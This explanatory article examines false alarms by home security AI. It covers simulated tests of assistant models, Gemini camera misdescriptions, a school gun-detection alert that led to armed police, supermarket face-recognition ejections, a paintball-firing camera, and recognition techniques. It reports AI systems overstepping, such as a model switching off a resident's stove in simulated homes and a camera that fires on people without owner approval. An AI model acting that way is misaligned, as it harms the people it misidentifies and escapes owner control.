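Gemma, a model with freely downloadable weights, made no forbidden interventions in the main test. It left the cook alone, and when a watering can spilled, it looked at the can, told the resident and left the water on. An owner worried about false alarms might choose it over Astra based on that result.

Gemma was also nearly useless in an emergency. Across all its runs in the main house, including the follow-up experiments, it made one of the 20 emergency calls that the tasks required. It never shut off the water during the real leak. In a separate task with three residents, it found the one who had fallen, but it did not call for help. A device that does nothing raises no false alarms, so a low count of wrongful actions is meaningful only alongside a count of the emergencies the device handled.

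Gemma made no forbidden interventions in the main run, but it made them in 15 episodes when the researchers ran it once in each of ten other simulated homes. These runs used only tasks that a scripted robot with inside knowledge could complete. Gemma switched off a cooking resident's stove in seven of the eight homes where that task came up. Its success rate was 42%, compared with 60% for the same mix of tasks in the main house. A maker that tests a robot in only one home could easily conclude, wrongly, that it never overreacts.

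Telling the models what their actions cost did not help either. The simulation assigns every action a cost, from 1 unit for an image from a house camera to 42 for a message to emergency services. The models could not see these costs in the main runs. When they could, Astra passed 10 tasks instead of 12 and Gemma 10 instead of 11. Both had lower total costs, partly because they left work undone, and Gemma now switched off the cook's stove. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they give no reason to think that showing costs makes a model weigh its actions well.

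The simulation paused while a model worked out its next step, which helped slow models. Counting only the models' computing time, the median delay before an intervention ranged from 5 seconds for Astra to 89 seconds for Qwen, by which time a person in a real home would have gone upstairs.

### A person in an empty living room

The best-known product of this kind is Google's Gemini for Home, which reached its first users in October 2025. Its Home Brief feature summarises the day's camera footage in a few sentences. Android Authority's *People think Google Home's latest feature might be in need* (2025) collected complaints about the summaries from Reddit. One user complained that a summary described somebody walking into the living room, sitting down in a recliner and coming back that evening, when nobody had been home for 24 hours. Another user said that the cameras mistook a passing car's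 headlights for a person moving about in the room.

Face recognition alone would probably not have reported a visitor in the recliner, because the chair was empty and there was no face to mistake for a stranger's. A model that describes whole scenes can misread the scene and describe its mistake as a sequence of events. An owner on holiday may find a description of a man in the recliner more convincing than a bare "person detected" alert.

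The same article quotes other users who found their summaries accurate, but neither group's accounts can be used to calculate an error rate. Complaints continued after the first weeks. In Android Authority's *Gemini's camera AI thinks Aussie wildlife are people and cats are raccoons*, an Australian user reports that the cameras sometimes labelled kangaroos and wallabies as people.

Google has changed a good deal since the launch, and several of the changes bear on false alarms:

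- Gemini no longer writes descriptions of events in which the camera detected only generic motion, according to Android Central's *This Google Home update improves Gemini's voice assistant and simplifies AI descriptions*. Google presented this as a way to reduce clutter. It may also prevent some invented visitors, though not those that begin with the camera mistaking headlights for a person.
- In June 2026 Google began updating each home's library of familiar faces automatically with recent examples, and using clothing as an extra clue when a face is out of view, according to Droid Life's *Google Home and Gemini for Home Just Got Massive Updates* (2026). Recent pictures should help with a new beard or a growing child. If the software ever files a stranger's face under a resident's name, though, the error could now enter the library without anyone having approved it.
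- In November 2026 Google made the edges of activity zones, the areas an owner marks for alerts, more precise on its newest wired cameras. Sharma (2026), in *Google Home cameras are getting smarter with audio-aware alerts*, reports that this should cut notifications about cars, animals and movement just outside a zone.

Descriptions can now also mention sounds, such as footsteps and breaking glass, but only if something the camera sees has already triggered a recording. If a window breaks in the next room while nothing moves in front of the lens, the camera doesn't report it.

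Google says its refined descriptions are more accurate but gives no error rates from before or after the refinement, so it is unclear whether the cameras now report fewer people who aren't there.

The vision-language model's description can also arrive too late to prevent a false alarm. According to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features*, the phone may first show "Person seen" and later replace this with a fuller description, such as a person riding a bike outside. The simple detector still determines whether the phone buzzes, though the fuller description can then calm a worried owner who waits for it.

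Google now lets owners describe an event in ordinary language and have a routine start in the house when the model detects it, as Engadget's *Google updates Gemini for Home with AI-powered camera automations* reports. An owner might ask for every light to come on and a speaker to play a loud warning whenever a stranger walks into the living room. If the camera still mistakes headlights for people, a car passing at two in the morning could then wake the whole family.

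## What a false alarm can do to the person it is about

A false alarm that only wakes a family at night does little harm, but a home robot that mistook a resident for an intruder could injure her. As of December 2026, no such injury has been documented. That is only weak evidence of safety, because few homes have a robot strong enough to hurt anyone, and even fewer have one that uses force against strangers. Milder harms have already happened in homes, and some worse ones have happened in a school and in shops when people acted on alarms raised by software.

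| Harm | What the system must be able to do | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|
| A worrying message | Notify a phone | Yes, in homes |
| Being recorded and followed | Film people and move around | Recording, yes, in homes; following, probably, since Astro may follow people it fails to recognise |
| Being locked out | Control a lock | Yes, in one home, for a few seconds |
| A public accusation | Alert staff who can eject people | Yes, in shops |
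| Armed police | Alert someone who can call them | Yes, at a school |
| Physical force | Fire something, push or grip | No documented case; foreseeable |

The harm a false alarm does to someone depends mostly on what the system can do next, and very little on how wrong it was. The doorbell that compared a cartoon Batman with its owner's family made an absurd mistake, but he only had to type a PIN. The school software's mistake was more understandable, yet it led police to point guns at a boy.

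If the nurse got a low score in the dark hall, a fixed camera would send a phone alert, a patrol robot would chase the nurse, and an armed robot would leave a bruise. *Security Camera Gets Several Defensive Upgrades* (Cockfield, 2026) describes a hobbyist's garage camera that tracks objects and aims a Nerf gun. Replacing the foam darts with something harder would make every error hurt more, even though the tracking would be just as accurate.

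### Police at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old pupil, was sitting with teammates on benches outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He had a bag of crisps. The county's schools use Omnilert, software that searches their security camera images for guns, and it flagged him.

According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the software issued its alert at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06 the school system's director of school safety, a safety manager and a facilitator from the police department had reviewed and cancelled it. Under the county's procedure, that should have ended the matter. But at 7:17 the school's principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who phoned the local precinct because it was after hours. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report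 of a suspicious person with a weapon.

Allen said in WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* that about eight police cars then pulled up, and officers came out with their guns pointed at him and told him to get on the ground. They handcuffed him, though he had no gun.

The reviewers had reached the right answer 17 minutes before the police arrived. Maryland's inspector general for education investigated why the response continued anyway, and The Baltimore Banner reported the findings. Fifteen people had received the alert, five in the school system and ten in the police department, most of them for information only. The principal opened the alert as a text message, followed the link to the video and paused it to enlarge the picture. The inspector general noted that someone who zoomed in could overlook the text cancelling the alert. The principal then tried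 to reach the safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after talking to police who had already cleared the grounds.

A family could easily repeat this sequence. A robot might send "stranger in the hall" to four phones, and the nurse's husband recognizes her and dismisses the alert. Her mother-in-law, forty miles away, is still enlarging the picture, doesn't notice the dismissal, and calls the police.

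School officials said that Omnilert had worked as intended, and in a sense it had. It flags possible guns for people to review, and fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 needed a call to the police. Such a system is acceptable only if nearly all the alerts that don't need the police go no further than the reviewers. The alert about Allen went further, and according to his grandfather, he is now in therapy and avoids the benches where it happened.

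A company spokesperson said that the lighting and other problems with the image made the bag look like a gun. But the inspector general concluded that the position and angle of Allen's hand near his hip had triggered the software, not the bag.

Allen is Black, and his grandfather believes that race played a part. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software looks only at a moving object and does not consider race. That does not settle the question, because software can make more errors about one group without taking race as an input, as NIST found with face recognition. The finding also does not address the grandfather's doubt that the principal would have called the police about white pupils.

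Judging by WMAR's headline, *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*, the officers had some doubts themselves, but the department defended its actions. Officers who hear that someone has a gun have to take it seriously until they can check. It is therefore dangerous for a machine's guess to trigger a call to the police, even if everyone who handles the call behaves reasonably.

A wrong face match can also bring police to someone's home, though the example here involves police software rather than a household device. Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer, was working at his parents' house in Southampton when officers handcuffed him over a burglary in a city he had never visited. *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, by Wilding and Booth, reports that the face-matching software had confused him with another man and that he spent nearly ten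 hours in custody.

### An alert about another shopper

On 6 August 2026, Matt Arnold was at a Sainsbury's supermarket in East Dulwich, London, buying drinks and snacks for a comedy night. He had scanned his shopping and his loyalty card and was waiting for someone to approve the alcohol. Two managers came over, told him they could not serve him because of an incident earlier in the week, and asked him to leave.

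The shop uses Facewatch, a service that compares customers' faces with a watchlist of people shops have reported for theft or aggression. Both companies deny that the software failed. In Asian Trader's *Sainsbury’s pauses Facewatch system in East Dulwich store after customer wrongly challenged*, Facewatch said that it had sent a correct alert and that the retailer had mishandled it. Sainsbury's also blamed human error. On this account, the alert was about another customer and the managers confronted the wrong man. IBTimes UK's *Sainsbury's Facial Recognition Failure* reports that alerts can stay on staff devices for up to an hour, which makes such a mix-up easier to understand.

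Arnold also said that, as he left, he saw his face circled in red on an overhead monitor. That is hard to explain if the alert was about somebody else, unless the monitor circles faces for other reasons. Neither company has published the alert, so nobody outside them can check whom it was about.

Something similar had happened in January at the Elephant and Castle branch. Eastern Eye's *Sainsbury's wrongly ejects shopper over facial recognition error* reports that two staff members and a security guard removed Warren Rajah, who had shopped there for ten years, after another person in the shop triggered the alert. Rajah had to send Facewatch his photograph and a copy of his passport to find out that he was not on the watchlist.

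Sainsbury's says that Facewatch is 99.98% accurate. IBTimes UK's *Sainsbury's AI Facial Recognition Flags Innocent Shopper as Shoplifter* explains that this figure covers two algorithms and a human check, but not what happens after the alert reaches a shop worker's device. Facewatch sent British retailers 297,433 alerts between January and June. If 0.02% of those were wrong, there were about 59 wrong alerts in six months, and that total would not include Rajah's ejection or one like Arnold's. Sainsbury's credits the cameras with a 46% fall in theft, aggression and antisocial behaviour, and plans to add them to about 150 more shops before Christmas.

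A home alert can go wrong in the same way. A robot might correctly report a stranger in the garden, but by the time a neighbour comes round with a torch, the stranger has gone and the teenage son, whom the neighbour has never met, is putting his bicycle away. The neighbour could mistake him for the stranger, and better face recognition would not prevent that, because the robot's report was correct.

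### Five seconds to leave the property

PaintCam Eve, a security camera with a built-in paintball gun, is the clearest attempt to sell households a camera that uses force. The Slovenian company OZ-IT announced it in April 2024. In *PaintCam Paintball-firing Security Cam*, the camera's creator, Srečko, traces the idea to a phone call he received while 6,000 kilometres from home. An intruder had got into the house while his wife and 10-year-old child were there alone. The police caught the man, but Srečko wanted something that could act when he was away.

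When the camera detects someone it does not recognise, it plays a warning that calls the person "non-authorised personnel" and gives them five seconds to leave the property (TNW, *Intruders beware*, 2024). If the person stays, the camera fires paintballs or, if the owner has chosen them, tear gas pellets. *Paintball Shooting Security Camera Targets and Fires Pellets at Intruders* (Shandil, 2025) describes a later version, shown at the CES trade fair, that lets the owner mark out a warning zone and an action zone and choose between automatic and manual defence.

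The countdown would protect a trespasser better than a resident, because a trespasser knows the warning is meant for him and can turn back. A resident who hears it on her own drive will probably assume it is meant for someone else, or hurry to her front door, which takes her further into the property. A deaf resident may not hear the warning, and a small child may not understand it. Five seconds also leaves very little time to get out of range. A person walking at an ordinary 1.4 metres a second covers seven metres in that time, while Prelaunch's *Eve* advertises a range of 98 feet, or about 30 metres.

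If a stranger appears beside someone the camera recognises, the camera asks the owner what to do. Popular Science's *Startup pitches a paintball-armed, AI-powered home security camera* describes the promotional video, in which a daughter waves frantically at the camera to save her boyfriend, and her father, watching on his phone, spares him. Asking the owner is a sensible use of context, and it would also help the nurse if she came home with her husband and the camera recognised him, but not if she came home alone.

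The rule also depends on the owner responding. According to The Washington Times (2024), the camera asks the owner to verify its actions but can also operate on its own when the internet is down. An owner who is abroad during an outage therefore cannot stop it from acting against someone it has misidentified.

The marketing's promises of precision are mostly about aim. Prelaunch's page says that laser targeting prevents wasted shots at innocent passers-by. But if the camera has mistaken the nurse for an intruder, better aim makes the paintball more likely to hit her. The page also says the software can tell an intruder from a niece coming home from school, but it gives no error rate. Popular Science inferred from the list of features that only the most expensive of the three models had face recognition, in which case the other two could not have told the niece from anyone else.

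Suppose the imaginary hall camera, with its 91 false alarms a year, controlled a gun like this one. Even if residents got out of range or stopped the gun 19 times in 20, it would still shoot at someone in the household four or five times a year. A paintball usually leaves a bruise, but it can blind an unprotected eye, which is why players wear goggles. Tear gas in a porch would reach everyone standing there.

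Few people, and perhaps nobody, seem ever to have owned a PaintCam. Dumanić's crowdfunding page, *PaintCam Paintball & AI Detection Security Camera*, records $86,247 from 60 backers and estimates shipping in December 2024. In January 2025, Shandil expected it to ship early that year. The crowdfunding page lists the camera as a prototype, meaning the team has a working demo but not the final product. There is no public evidence that any backer received one, though a small company could have sent out a few dozen without attracting notice. There are no reports of injuries either, but with so few cameras in use, if any, we can't tell from this whether the design was safe.

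### How hard a home humanoid can hit

A humanoid robot can hurt someone without a gun. 1X sells NEO, among the first humanoid robots that households can order, as a household assistant rather than a guard. According to OODA Loop's *1X NEO*, the company planned its first deliveries to private customers in the United States by the end of 2026, at a price of at least $20,000 or about $500 a month.

NEO weighs 66 pounds (30 kg) and can lift 154 pounds (70 kg), the weight of many adults. 1X lists a top running speed of 6.2 metres a second and a top hand speed of 8 metres a second, which is as fast as an object moves after falling 3.3 metres. The Robot Report describes features meant to make NEO safe near people, including a soft polymer body from head to toe and tendon-driven joints designed to move gently.

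1X also gives NEO a head injury criterion below 250. Engineers developed this measure for car crashes, and they calculate it from how sharply a blow accelerates the head:

HIC = the largest value of (t₂ − t₁) × (average acceleration between t₁ and t₂)^2.5

Time is in seconds and acceleration in multiples of gravity. A blow that accelerated the head at an average of 49 g for 15 thousandths of a second would score about 250. American crash rules allow a score of up to 700 over the same period for a dummy the size of an average man. If NEO's figure holds for its fastest movements, a direct blow to the head is unlikely to cause a severe injury.

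The measure leaves out much of the harm a robot could do in a hallway, such as gripping a resident too hard or stepping in front of her and causing her to fall downstairs. A fall is likely to be more dangerous to an 80-year-old than the robot's grip.

A lawsuit over another company's humanoid contains much more alarming figures. *Engineer says he was fired after warning* (Ngo, 2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at Figure AI, sued the company for wrongful termination on 21 November 2025. Gruendel alleges that impact tests on the F.02 robot produced more than twice the force needed to break an adult's skull (Robotics and Automation News, 2025). He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a gash three-quarters of an inch deep in a steel refrigerator door. According to Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, Gruendel grew more worried when Figure turned towards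 the home market, because the robots allegedly lacked a reliable way to sense people nearby.

Gruendel made these claims in an employment dispute with Figure, which has called them false and says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance. They are still physically plausible, since a machine that can carry heavy loads quickly can also hit hard unless its makers limit its force. None of the claims involves a robot mistaking someone for an intruder. A recognition error could make a humanoid strike someone only if the robot had a rule for making physical contact with people it judged to be intruders, and neither company advertises such a rule.

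### Relatives shot as burglars

People with guns already mistake family members for intruders, sometimes fatally. In September 2012, a man in New Fairfield, Connecticut, shot his 15-year-old son, who died at the scene. The man's sister, who lived next door, had phoned him because she thought someone was trying to break into her house. He took a handgun outside and fired at a figure in dark clothes and a ski mask who was coming towards him with something shiny in one hand, not realising that it was his son, carrying a knife.

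The father knew his son's face better than any robot could from stored templates, but the mask kept him from recognising it, as it would a camera. He also had misleading context, because his sister had just told him there was a burglar. A robot that detects breaking glass before it meets an unrecognised resident would be in a similar position.

Nobody knows how often this happens, because American crime and death statistics have no category for people shot by relatives who took them for intruders. The closest figures come from *Injuries and Deaths Due to Firearms in the Home* (Kellermann and colleagues, 1998), which covers 626 shootings in or around homes in Memphis, Seattle and Galveston. Of these, 54 were unintentional and 13 were legally justifiable or in self-defence. A shooting like the one in New Fairfield does not fit neatly into either group, because the father meant to fire but did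 not mean to shoot his son, so the study can't be used to estimate how often such shootings happen.

The comparison between a frightened householder and an armed robot is imperfect. The householder has seconds to decide and may be in real danger, whereas the robot is in no danger and can wait. But most householders never fire at anyone, while an armed robot would apply its rule at every sighting, dozens of times a day, so even a small chance of error would add up. Whether force could be justified at all depends on the rules that govern a robot's responses.

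### Alarms that people stop answering

False alarms can also harm a household by teaching it to ignore the real one. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) describes a laboratory experiment in which alarms interrupted students during a demanding task. The alarms were real 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, and about nine in ten students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were real. A household that did the same with the imaginary camera, where 1 alarm in 9,150 is real, would ignore practically all of them, including the one set off by a burglar.

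People may disconnect a home alarm that often goes off falsely. In *Ionization and Photoelectric Smoke Alarms in Rural Alaskan Homes*, Fazzini, Perkins and Grossman (2000) compared two villages fitted with ionisation alarms and two fitted with photoelectric ones. The ionisation alarms, which react easily to cooking, went off falsely at more than eight times the rate of the photoelectric ones. After six months, residents had disconnected 19% of the ionisation alarms and 4% of the photoelectric ones. Other differences between the villages may have contributed, but it is plausible that false alarms led residents to disconnect them.

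People sometimes keep responding to true alarms even when many alarms are false. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens and colleagues (2009) studied how air traffic controllers reacted to warnings that two aircraft were getting too close. Nearly half the warnings were false. Controllers at centres with more false warnings left more warnings unanswered, but there was no sign that they missed more true ones or reacted more slowly. They could see the aircraft on their own screens and often acted before the warning came. An owner may be able to do something similar with clear live video, but not with only the words "unknown person".

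The principal at Kenwood acted on an alert even though most earlier alerts had been harmless. One reason may be that the alert was about a possible gun. Ignoring a gun at a school could lead to many deaths, so a person may reasonably respond even when nearly every earlier alert was wrong. A principal may also see few of the thousands of alerts that go out across a county.

When a camera mistakes a resident for an intruder, she is usually safer if the owner ignores the alert, because nobody rushes downstairs or calls the police. Ignoring alerts becomes dangerous if the system acts unless someone stops it. An owner who has silenced notifications after many false alarms will not see the next alert. If the system fires a paintball gun after a countdown unless the owner cancels it, a resident on the drive then has only the countdown to protect her.

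## Recognising residents more reliably and admitting doubt

A home system can raise fewer false alarms by recognising residents more often, or by reporting an uncertain match instead of labelling a resident a stranger. Both usually make the home somewhat less secure, so a maker has to count the impostors each change would let in as well as the residents it would help.

### Templates that keep up with a face

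When a resident's face has changed, the obvious fix is to store newer pictures. Google's automatic updates do this for camera owners in its early-access programme. Schoon, in *Google Home finally has a plan to fix Nest Cam ‘Familiar Faces’*, explains that the software previously went through the whole library of old snapshots. According to Neowin's *Google Home Spring 2026 Update brings new automation starters, camera features* (2026), the software now deletes blurry, small and non-frontal faces. That should remove many bad pictures, but sharp front views may be a poor match for what a low robot's camera captures when someone walks past.

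Automatic updates can keep up with a gradual change, such as a growing beard, but not with a sudden one, such as a mask, because the camera can add a new picture to someone's profile only if it recognises them. If it fails to recognise the nurse on the first evening, it adds no new pictures of the nurse to the library.

Apple's Face ID can adapt to changes in a user's face. According to Apple's *Facial matching security*, the phone may store a new template after a successful match and use it for a limited number of further matches. If a match narrowly fails and the user enters the passcode straight afterwards, the phone takes another picture of the face and adds it to the template. Someone who shaves off a full beard has to enter the passcode before the phone updates its record of their face, according to Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology*.

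The passcode works because it is evidence of identity that doesn't come from the face. A home system could use a door code in the same way, saving the picture when someone it almost recognised enters the nurse's code. Each resident would need a separate code, because the system couldn't tell from a shared family code whose template to update.

This leniency could let a brother who looks like the owner and knows the passcode become part of the owner's template without either of them intending it. That could explain a video covered in MacRumors' *Face ID Appears to Fail at Telling Apart Brothers Who Aren't Twins* (2017), though two similar faces would explain it just as well. Storing a second look also raises the chance of a false match. Apple puts the chance that a random person could unlock a phone at less than 1 in a million with one enrolled appearance, and up to 1 in 500,000 with two.

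### When the wrong picture gets in

If a camera saves a stranger's picture under a resident's name, it becomes more likely to accept that stranger again and to save more pictures of him. Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues (2020), in *Are Adaptive Face Recognition Systems still Necessary?*, measured how much this matters using pictures of 46 people who had photographed themselves daily, some for up to twelve years. Each person's template began with five pictures. The researchers fed in the rest in nine chronological batches and tested each updated template on the next batch.

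The table gives the average equal error rate for the more accurate of the two face models tested. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where false rejections and false acceptances are equally common.

| How the templates changed | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| They stayed as they were | 2.54% |
| The system added every picture that seemed to match | 2.70% |
| The system kept only the five pictures closest to the person's average | 0.62% |

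Adding every apparent match to a person's stored pictures worked no better than adding none, probably because pictures of other people accumulated. Keeping five typical pictures cut errors by three quarters. A single wrong picture usually lies far from the person's average, so this selection rule excludes it.

A system can also be too cautious about updating its templates. In *Hybrid Template Update System for Unimodal Biometric Systems*, which used typing rhythms, Giot, Rosenberger and Dorizzi (2012) point out that a system that skips too many genuine samples fails to keep up with changes in the person.

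Yao, Nazarovs and colleagues (2026) reported a more encouraging result in *Identity-Conditioned Score Fusion for Open-Set Person Re-Identification*. They added recognised videos to the library as they arrived, and recognition improved even when the threshold for adding a video was low. But everyone in that test seems to have been enrolled already, so although the system could confuse two enrolled people, it could not mistake a stranger for one of them.

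In a home, the danger depends on who visits. If the camera sees unenrolled visitors 104 times a year and the robot mistakes them for a resident in 1% of those sightings, about one wrong picture enters the library each year. That hardly matters among hundreds of pictures, but it would be a fifth of a five-picture template. A resident's brother who visits every week and is mistaken for the resident half the time would add 26 pictures a year, enough to shift the average that the selection rule relies on.

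Google lets owners delete wrong snapshots or move them to another profile, and advises removing them as soon as possible to make a repeat of the mistake less likely. These errors can now have bigger consequences. Google says that since May 2026 a named person's arrival can start a home routine, as in its example "Luke gets out of car". If a neighbour's picture gets into Luke's profile, the neighbour may start Luke's routine.

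### A towel and no phone

A system that also looks for a resident's phone can still recognise the resident when face recognition fails. Suppose face recognition fails on 2% of sightings of residents, and the system can't detect a resident's phone nearby on 10%. If either cue is enough and the two fail independently, both fail on 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.2% of sightings. With 18,250 sightings a year, the number of times the system fails to recognise a resident falls from 365 to about 37.

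But a resident who has just left the shower has wet hair, a towel round her head and no phone. Suppose this describes 1 sighting in 100, and that face recognition then fails half the time. If the overall failure rates are still 2% and 10%, the sum becomes:

both fail after a shower = 0.01 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.5%

both fail at other times = 0.99 × 0.0152 × 0.0909 ≈ 0.14%

both fail overall ≈ 0.64%

That is 116 unrecognised sightings a year, three times as many as the simple multiplication gave, even though neither cue fails more often on its own. A maker that tests each cue separately and multiplies the results will miss this, so it has to count how often the cues fail together.

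Using the phone as a cue also makes the robot accept more burglars as residents, because people leave their phones on kitchen tables. Suppose the robot mistakes a burglar's face for a resident's 5% of the time, and a burglar is near a resident's phone 20% of the time. The figures in the table are again calculated as if the cues were independent.

| Rule | Residents unrecognised | Burglars accepted |
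|---|---|---|
| Face only | 2% | 5% |
| Phone only | 10% | 20% |
| Either is enough | 0.2% | 24% |
| Both are necessary | 11.8% | 1% |

Accepting either cue nearly eliminates failures to recognise residents, but it lets through almost five times as many burglars as checking the face alone. Requiring both lets through fewer burglars but fails to recognise more residents. Most real systems add up scores from several cues, which gives results somewhere in between, so the weight of each cue is important.

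### Face, body and walk

Yao and colleagues combined models that recognise people by face, body and, in one test, the way they walk. They evaluated these combinations on three datasets in which people change clothes. They set each system to accept 1% of people who were not enrolled, then measured how many enrolled people it missed.

| Collection | Face alone | Best single model | Simple combination | Yao and colleagues' method |
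|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCVID (video) | 13.0% | 13.0% | 13.2% | 9.2% |
| MEVID (video) | 98.8% | 49.7% | 52.1% | 49.0% |
| LTCC (photographs) | 99.8% | 42.0% | 48.3% | 31.1% |

The simple combination, which put all the scores on a common scale and merged them, did no better than the best single model on any of the three collections. Adding a weak cue can therefore be useless or even harmful. On LTCC, the face model recognised almost nobody, and giving its scores full weight made the combined result worse.

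Yao and colleagues instead gave each enrolled person their own set of weights. For every model, they calculated how well it separated that person from the others on file:

separation = (average score against the person's own pictures − average score against other people's) / typical spread of the scores

If two sisters have similar faces but different builds, the body model gets more weight for both. The final weights are the average of these weights and equal weights, because an estimate from a few pictures can be misleading.

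The method also adjusts for how easily other people match a given resident. A resident whom strangers tend to resemble effectively needs a higher score. Most of the benefit came from this step. Without it, the method missed 15.3% of people on CCVID and 52.6% on MEVID, worse than the best single model on both.

Even the best results leave many residents unrecognised, and the LTCC figure varied by about 19 percentage points depending on which people were randomly chosen for enrolment. Yao and colleagues also acknowledge that their method ignores correlations between cues, the problem the shower example illustrates.

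### A voice in a noisy kitchen

Voice seems a good complement to the face because it changes little when someone wears a mask or a new coat. In *Multimodal Person Concept Model for Person Identification under Varying Observation Conditions*, Okitani and Hagiwara (2026) tested a system meant for household robots that used pictures, voices and the words people said. The six participants were in their twenties. In some recordings they had changed their clothes, put on headphones or turned away, and in others the researchers added kitchen noise. The table shows how often the system identified the right person.

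| What had changed | Picture alone | Voice alone | Picture, voice and words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% | 89% | 98% |
| Appearance | 79% | 89% | 85% |
| Background noise | 98% | 53% | 97% |
| Appearance, noise and transcribed words | 77% | 53% | 76% |

When only appearance changed, the extra cues raised accuracy from 79% to 85%, though voice alone would have been more accurate. The extra cues did not improve accuracy when everything changed at once. A microphone may therefore not help a robot recognise a resident who comes home in a hood while the extractor fan is running.

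The test included no strangers, so the right answer was always one of six names. It also used ten-second clips of people talking about themselves from a metre away. *Cognitive architecture aided by working-memory for self-supervised multi-modal humans recognition* (2021) describes an earlier project with 12 people, in which a robot's voice model was right 65% of the time. The nurse comes in at eleven at night and tries not to wake anyone, so neither system would have any speech to analyse.

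### A third label

Some sightings will remain doubtful however many cues a system uses. A system with a single threshold must label each of these with either a name or "unrecognised". In *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition*, Günther, Cruz and Rudd (2017) call it a widespread misconception that a threshold on ordinary similarity scores handles unknown people well. In their tests, a method based on the statistics of extreme scores did better.

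A robot can also be unsure for different reasons. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (Mahdavi and Carvalho, 2021) distinguishes an input that could belong to several known classes from one that belongs to none. The robot described in *FaceBots* (2009) treated the two alike, and called a face "unknown" if no candidate scored clearly higher than the others or if the best score was too low. A home robot should separate the two cases, because a face that fits both a mother and daughter who live there very probably belongs to one of them and not to an intruder.

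This example rule uses invented thresholds. The system names the person if the best score is at least 0.60 and at least 0.10 above the next. If two residents score at least 0.60 but their scores are less than 0.10 apart, it reports "a resident". It reports "not enrolled" only if the face is clear and uncovered and the best score is below 0.40. In all other cases, it reports "not sure".

| In front of the camera | Best score | Next score | Label |
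|---|---|---|---|
| The husband in good light | 0.82 | 0.30 | His name |
| The daughter, who looks like her mother | 0.66 | 0.64 | A resident |
| The nurse in cap and mask | 0.52 | 0.35 | Not sure |
| A plumber facing the camera | 0.21 | 0.19 | Not enrolled |
| Someone seen from behind | None | None | Not sure |

The requirement that the face be clearly visible matters as much as the thresholds. A large mask might lower the nurse's score to 0.30, and a rule based only on scores would then classify her, with some confidence, as a stranger.

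The bell-curve example shows roughly how much a third label would help. Suppose a maker keeps both the current threshold and the one a step lower, and labels everything between them "not sure".

| Label | Resident sightings a year | Burglars |
|---|---|---|
| A resident's name | 18,159 | 5% |
| Not sure | 88 | 21% |
| Not enrolled | 3 | 74% |

The household gets three false "not enrolled" alarms a year instead of 91. Lowering the threshold alone would have achieved the same reduction, but the system would have accepted 26% of burglars as residents instead of 5%.

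Nest cameras follow a similar rule when they send a plain "person" alert about a face they are unsure of. The alert is true whoever is there, and it doesn't label anyone a stranger. But this weakens security, because a burglar with a covered face also gets the milder label and can keep it for as long as his face stays covered. Owners may also mute "person" alerts, since most will be about their own family. A third label doesn't help residents if the robot's rules treat "not sure" like "stranger", as the leaked design for Astro did after 30 seconds.

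### A list of names with a stated error rate

The thresholds in that rule are guesses. Conformal prediction is a way of setting a cut-off from data so that the error rate is known in advance. Instead of a single name, it returns a set of possible names, and the set should include the right one at least, say, 95% of the time. With 99 test sightings, it works like this:

1. Collect 99 sightings of residents, on separate occasions, and have someone confirm who each person is.
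2. Give each sighting a strangeness score, such as 1 minus its similarity to the right person's template.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. For a 5% error rate the cut-off is the 95th smallest, because (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95.
4. When a new face appears, calculate its strangeness against each enrolled person, and keep every name that scores at or below the cut-off.

If the new sighting is of the same kind as the other 99, its score for the right name is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked. Five of those places are above the cut-off, so the method leaves out the right name at most 5% of the time.

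Suppose the cut-off is 0.45. A face in a dim hall has a strangeness of 0.42 against the mother, 0.44 against the daughter and 0.80 against the father. The set is {mother, daughter}, so the system need not raise an alarm. The nurse in her mask has a similarity of 0.52 to her own template, so her strangeness is 0.48, just above the cut-off, and the set is empty.

An error rate of 5% is also far too high for a camera that sees residents 50 times a day, because 912 sets a year could leave out the right name. Lowering the rate to 0.5% takes at least 199 confirmed sightings. A rate of 1 in 20,000, which kept false alarms below one a year, takes at least 19,999, and few households would confirm that many.

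The guarantee assumes that the data are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the old and new sightings together would make no statistical difference. A changed appearance breaks this assumption. If nobody wore a mask in the 99 sightings, the guarantee doesn't cover masked faces, and the method could leave out the nurse every evening in flu season. Adding masked sightings in their usual proportion restores the guarantee, but only on average over all sightings, so most of the 5% of errors could still involve her.

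Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) explain in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* that no method can guarantee the same error rate for every kind of input without stronger assumptions or unlimited data. A maker could calibrate masked faces separately, but the cut-off for them would be looser, so more masked strangers would have a resident's name in their set.

Strangers cause another problem, because a set made up only of enrolled names can never contain the right answer for a plumber. Xie and colleagues calculate that if 10% of sightings are of people who are not on file, a method that aims to be right 95% of the time will be right only 85% to 90% of the time. They propose testing whether the person might be new and, if so, adding a "joker" to the set, a placeholder for anyone the system has never seen. For the masked figure in the hall, a suitable set would be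 {nurse, joker}, meaning that the person may be the nurse or somebody new and the system cannot tell which.

### Five models and a vote

A model that judges a whole scene can also abstain. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran five vision-language models on the 1,203 home clips from SmartHome-Bench for *ALARM*, a joint project of the University of Washington and the camera maker Wyze. They measured how much the models' descriptions of a clip differed, how much their reasoning varied, and how likely they were to change their answers after reading a list of rules. ALARM combined these three measures into one uncertainty score. It set aside the 5% of clips with the highest scores for a person to judge, and the models voted on the rest.

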